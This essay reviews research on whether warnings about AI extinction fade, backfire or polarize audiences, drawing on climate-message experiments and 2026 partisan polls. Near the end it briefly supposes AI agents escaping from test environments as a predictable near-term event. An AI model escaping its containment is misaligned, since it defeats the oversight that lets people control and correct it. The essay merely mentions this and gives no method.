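If each monthly message shifts belief by one point and the effect has a half-life of 30 days, half of it remains when the next message arrives, so the combined effect can't exceed two points. With a half-life of one week, the limit is about 1.05 points, and a year of monthly messages achieves hardly more than the most recent one. A campaign whose messages fade that quickly would do better to save its money for the weeks before a legislative vote. This calculation optimistically assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first.

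Measuring the half-life of an AI message's effect would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an AI message or an irrelevant one, then ask both groups for their estimates immediately and again after one week, one month and three months. The main drawback is that it takes more people to detect an effect once it has shrunk. On the earlier assumption about how much answers vary, detecting a three-point effect would take about 250 people per group, and detecting one half that size would take about 1,000. Researchers would have to recruit more than that because some people won't answer the follow-ups. Of the 2,181 elites who read the opinion pieces, only 1,358 (62%) answered the follow-up after ten days, and at that rate each group would need about 1,600 recruits.

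## When do warnings cause backlash?

Backlash leaves a campaigner worse off than if they had said nothing, whereas a message whose effect fades leaves them back where they started. People use the term for at least four different things, and a warning can cause one without causing the others.

| What people call backlash | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Belief moves the wrong way | People randomly assigned to get a warning think extinction less likely than people who get none |
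| Anger at being pressured (reactance) | They report more irritation than people who read an equally long text about something else |
| Loss of trust in the messenger | They rate the speaker as less honest or less competent than people who haven't heard the warning do |
| Polarization | The gap in belief between political groups is wider among people who got the warning than among people who didn't |

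A lecture on AI risk can annoy people and still raise their estimate of the danger. A warning can also polarize people without lowering anyone's estimate. If it raises Democrats' estimates by six points and Republicans' by two, it has persuaded both groups but widened the gap between them by four.

Belief can fall after a warning without there being any backlash. When a text in the AI Impacts polls came with counterarguments, readers lowered their estimates in line with those counterarguments.

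Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, define backlash person by person. It happens when evidence for a claim leaves someone less favourable to the claim than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the evidence, so researchers have to compare groups, and an average can hide backlash. Suppose a warning raises the estimates of 70 people in every 100 by five points and lowers those of the other 30 by five:

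0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points

The warning would look mildly persuasive even though it had put off almost a third of its audience.

Researchers can look for hidden backlash by separately examining the people most likely to react badly, such as those who rejected the claim beforehand. They can also check whether answers vary more among people who saw the message than among those who didn't, since shifts in opposite directions tend to spread answers out. The second check is weak. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points to begin with, and the 30 people who moved down were a random mix, the standard deviation would rise only to about 25.4, a change too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

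### Small experiments on climate warnings

The best-known case that alarming messages backfire is Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Many people believe that the world is basically just and orderly. A catastrophe that ruins innocent lives threatens that belief, and people can protect it by denying that the catastrophe is coming.

Feinberg and Willer ran two experiments on whether dire climate messages backfire with people who believe in a just world. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first, which measured how strongly 97 undergraduates held that belief. Half then read a news article on global warming that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second,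 in which 45 people unscrambled sentences meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail", and then answered questions about climate change. Feinberg and Willer concluded that dire messages without solutions made people with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical, while dire messages with solutions made them less sceptical.

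These samples were very small. Dividing 97 students by article and by strong or weak belief leaves about 24 in each group. The margin of error on a difference between two such groups is nearly 0.6 standard deviations, while the average climate message shifts attitudes by 0.08. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg and Willer themselves joined in calling the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

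This theory predicts that extinction warnings should backfire badly, because the death of every child on Earth would be extremely unjust. But the Oxford student's most frightening article raised average perceived risk more than the hopeful ones did. Perceived risk could still have fallen among people who strongly believe in a just world.

Hart and Nisbet (2011), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, looked for backlash among Republicans. They recruited 240 adults at a shopping mall in rural upstate New York. A third read nothing. The rest read an invented news story about how climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors, with photographs of eight farmers at risk. In one version the farmers lived nearby, and in the other the same people were described as farmers in Georgia or France.

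Democrats identified with the farmers about equally wherever the farmers lived, while Republicans and independents identified less with distant ones. Hart and Nisbet reported that the story also backfired among Republicans, reducing their support for climate policy. But each version had only about 80 readers, and the sample leaned Democratic, so the result depends on perhaps 25 Republicans per group. It also concerns support for policy rather than belief. Even if the result is right, distance is less of a problem for extinction warnings, because extinction would kill the reader's neighbours as well as people far away.

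Jack Zhou's *Boomerangs versus Javelins* (2016) found more extensive backlash. Zhou showed Republicans various arguments for government action or personal engagement on climate change, and reported "widespread backfire". According to RealClimate (2016), the effects were two to three times as large among Republicans with a strong interest in politics, who made up about a third of the Republicans in the sample.

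### Larger experiments

Much of the worry about backfire comes from a study of false beliefs by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In it, according to Poynter (2016), conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics, and only the one about Iraqi weapons backfired. By the time they published *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and concluded that none of the corrections could trigger backfire.

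Correcting a fact may provoke people less than challenging their politics. Guess and Coppock therefore tested opinions as well, in three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. The first began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, and used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people. Among people who favoured stricter gun laws, graphs suggesting that gun control doesn't work reduced support for those laws by about seven percentage points. Evidence in favour of gun control had little effect on either side.

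In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos. The table shows how watching two videos on the same side, rather than one from each side, changed the hourly minimum wage they preferred.

| View beforehand | Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to a rise | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| In between | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| In favour of a rise | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

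Every group moved in the direction of the videos, though the 60-cent rise among opponents could be chance. In the death penalty experiment, supporters and opponents changed their belief that executions deter crime by about the same amount. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates ran in the expected direction. (*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some participant counts and estimates without changing the conclusions.)

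The 2026 climate megastudy is a better test of Zhou's claim because it had a large sample of Republicans and covered the same kind of subject. Voelkel and colleagues tested whether effects differed by party in 90 comparisons and found a significant difference in 12, more than the four or five expected by chance, but the differences were mostly small. One message, labelled "warmth framing", lowered concern by 0.76 points. But the study tested ten messages on four attitudes, and about one of those 40 tests would show a significant result in the wrong direction even if no message had any effect.

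Of the ten messages in the same megastudy, the one that raised belief in climate change most, by about three points, also reduced donations to environmental causes by about four. Whether a message seems to backfire can therefore depend on which outcome researchers measure.

The large experiments are good evidence that a single message rarely reduces belief on average, even among people who disagree with it. They are weaker evidence about bitter public arguments. Guess and Coppock speculate that people may distrust the other side's evidence when the two sides routinely insult each other, and a quiet online survey has no such insults. They also point out that researchers can demonstrate backlash but can never rule it out, and suggest that this may be why belief in backlash is so widespread.

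### Fear and something to do about it

Research on fear appeals, mostly in health campaigns, gives a more specific account of when frightening people backfires. A 2000 meta-analysis by the communication researchers Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong threats changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people they could do something about the danger. Without that, people tended to become defensive. A psychology reading group writing on Psych Your Mind (2013) wondered whether this might also apply to dire climate messages.

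In Witte's explanation, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they then consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. A frightened smoker who believes that quitting would help and is possible tries to quit, while one who thinks it is impossible manages the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the doctors are exaggerating.

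Extinction warnings are good at convincing people that the threat is serious but bad at convincing them that they can reduce it. Quitting smoking lowers the smoker's own risk, whereas one letter to a legislator hardly changes the chance of extinction. Instead of just telling people to "be aware" of the risk, a campaigner therefore has to persuade them that a particular law would reduce it and that enough others will help get the law passed.

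Adding a call to action to a warning can backfire. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites an experiment in which calls for people to change their behaviour lowered trust in climate scientists. People may want to know what would help and still resent a scientist who tells them to give up their car. AI campaigns have an advantage here because they mostly ask for limits on companies.

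Fear appeals may also have no effect. An earlier experiment found that a frightening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel readier for activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated it with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and found neither effect. In the 63-country climate experiment, "doom and gloom" messages increased sharing the most, but two of the researchers, quoted in Resilience, warned that such messages can also "induce helplessness". A viewer who feels helpless may still share a clip about extinction with people who might act on it.

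### Which politicians are talking

People can react against the politicians they associate with a message. Republicans became much more sceptical of climate science after the 1990s, and *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) attributes this largely to Republicans hearing Democrats endorse it. A Republican who knows little about the atmosphere but sees Democrats demanding action on the evening news may conclude that climate change is the other side's cause.

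Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism that goes back to 1986. They used software to count how often news stories carried messages about climate change from each party. According to Big Think, Democratic messages supporting the science increased before Republican scepticism did, while changes in scepticism did not predict changes in the messages. That order makes it less likely that the politicians were simply responding to public opinion.

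It doesn't rule out a common cause. A climate bill in Congress, for example, would lead Democrats to speak up and could also lead the oil industry to advertise against it. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans saw a statement on the scientific consensus along with a message from a Democrat or a Republican. The results supported the view that politicians' messages can themselves increase scepticism.

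Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives simply disliked science, following the news should have made no difference to their views on either subject. The difference may arise because politicians often argue about climate change but seldom about evolution.

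This suggests that a warning about AI could persuade Republicans in an experiment and still lose them in practice if nearly all the politicians who repeat it on television are Democrats. The effect may not be large, because arguments remain persuasive even when people know that their own party's leader disagrees. But someone who hears the argument only once or twice may be reminded every week for years which party is making it.

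### Liberals and conservatives on AI extinction

In March 2026, voters didn't clearly favor either party on AI. In an NBC News poll reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% said the Republicans handled the issue better, 19% said the Democrats and 33% said neither. One commenter on an earlier survey had joked that there was still time to polarize extinction risk, and another guessed in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* that it would eventually become a liberal issue.

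That guess now looks right. YouGov has reported each ideological group's concern about AI ending humanity for 2023 and September 2026. The table adds two related results by party, from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date | View | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
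|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

Conservatives were three points more concerned than liberals in 2023 and 17 points less concerned in 2026. Almost all of that 20-point swing came from liberals, whose concern rose 19 points. If each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error on that change would be about eight points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The one-point drop among conservatives is too small to distinguish from chance.

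This is polarization without any visible fall in belief. Conservatives were about as worried after the warnings of 2026 as they had been in 2023, but backlash could still have kept their concern from rising. The break-in at Hugging Face might have raised it to 55% if politicians had stayed out of the argument. Polls can't settle this, because they can't measure what conservatives would have believed if President Trump had never mentioned the subject.

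An obvious possible explanation is that conservatives followed Trump, who called fears of extinction a hoax in September 2026 and had dismissed worries about AI and jobs in an interview that February. However, Republicans don't always follow him on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) found in three surveys during 2025 that Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly opposed preemption, a policy Trump favoured that would stop states from regulating AI.

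The change was among liberals, which fits a mirror image of what Merkley and Stecula found. Liberals may have become more worried because a president they distrust told them not to be. An experiment could test both ideas by showing some people Trump's remark and others nothing, then asking everyone how likely extinction is. If the remark lowered conservatives' estimates, they were following him, and if it raised liberals' estimates, they were reacting against him.

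A related explanation is the industry's ties to the administration. Liberals who see AI companies as allies of Trump have another reason to think badly of their products, which would explain why Democrats are also more likely to call AI's risks in general very serious. The Engagious focus groups are mild evidence against this explanation, because liberals found the AI executives' warnings fairly convincing while conservatives discounted them. The evidence is only mild because someone can dislike an executive and still believe his admission.

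Differences in AI use don't explain much of the gap in worry between liberals and conservatives. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), 18% of very liberal Americans said they used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. But in 2023, frequent users were more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI, which would suggest that conservatives should be more worried. Liberals may also use AI less because it worries them. News habits are a more promising explanation, since liberals and conservatives follow different outlets, which may have covered the summer's events differently. Testing this would require tracking what the same people watched and believed over several months.

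The divide may be fairly recent. In the October 2025 survey that Travis M. describes, political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, although a survey of 403 people could easily miss a moderate gap. The divide also hasn't clearly spread to views on policy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that participants in its first round of research supported six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for particular laws may therefore be less affected by this polarization than one to change what people believe.

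### Failed predictions and "doomers"

Warnings that give a date can also cause backlash if the date passes and the prediction was wrong. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2031, critics will quote Jacob Coxon's remark about the end of the decade.

How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is a good judge or an alarmist warning of a danger that doesn't exist. The forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, and ten years pass safely. A safe decade had a 90% chance if the forecaster was right and was certain if the danger was imaginary, so the probability that the forecaster is a good judge becomes:

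(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The listener should barely change her mind. If the forecaster had said 90%, the same calculation would give 9%, and she would be right to stop listening.

People probably don't keep track this carefully. They can easily remember "AI could kill us all by 2030" as "he said we'd all be dead by 2030", and a sensible 10% forecast then loses as much trust as a reckless one. At least one person's scepticism draws on a failed prediction. This respondent told Rethink Priorities that they had predicted AI doom in a 1984 research paper. Campaigners can reduce the risk by stating the probability every time and by also predicting smaller events that could soon prove them right, such as AI agents escaping from test environments.

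"Doomer", a mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity, describes a type of person, so it could make listeners see the speaker as an outsider before they hear any argument. It could also suggest that the speaker would predict disaster whatever the evidence. On the Bayesian view, a warning from such a person gives listeners no reason to change their beliefs.

None of the experiments on AI messages by Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts, the Existential Risk Observatory, and Hou and colleagues reminded people of a failed forecast, or called the messenger a doomer for some readers and a researcher for others, so they don't measure how much either one weakens a warning. Both tests would be easy to add to an ordinary survey experiment. Researchers should ask about trust in the messenger as well as belief in the danger, because someone who has stopped trusting one forecaster may still believe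 the next.
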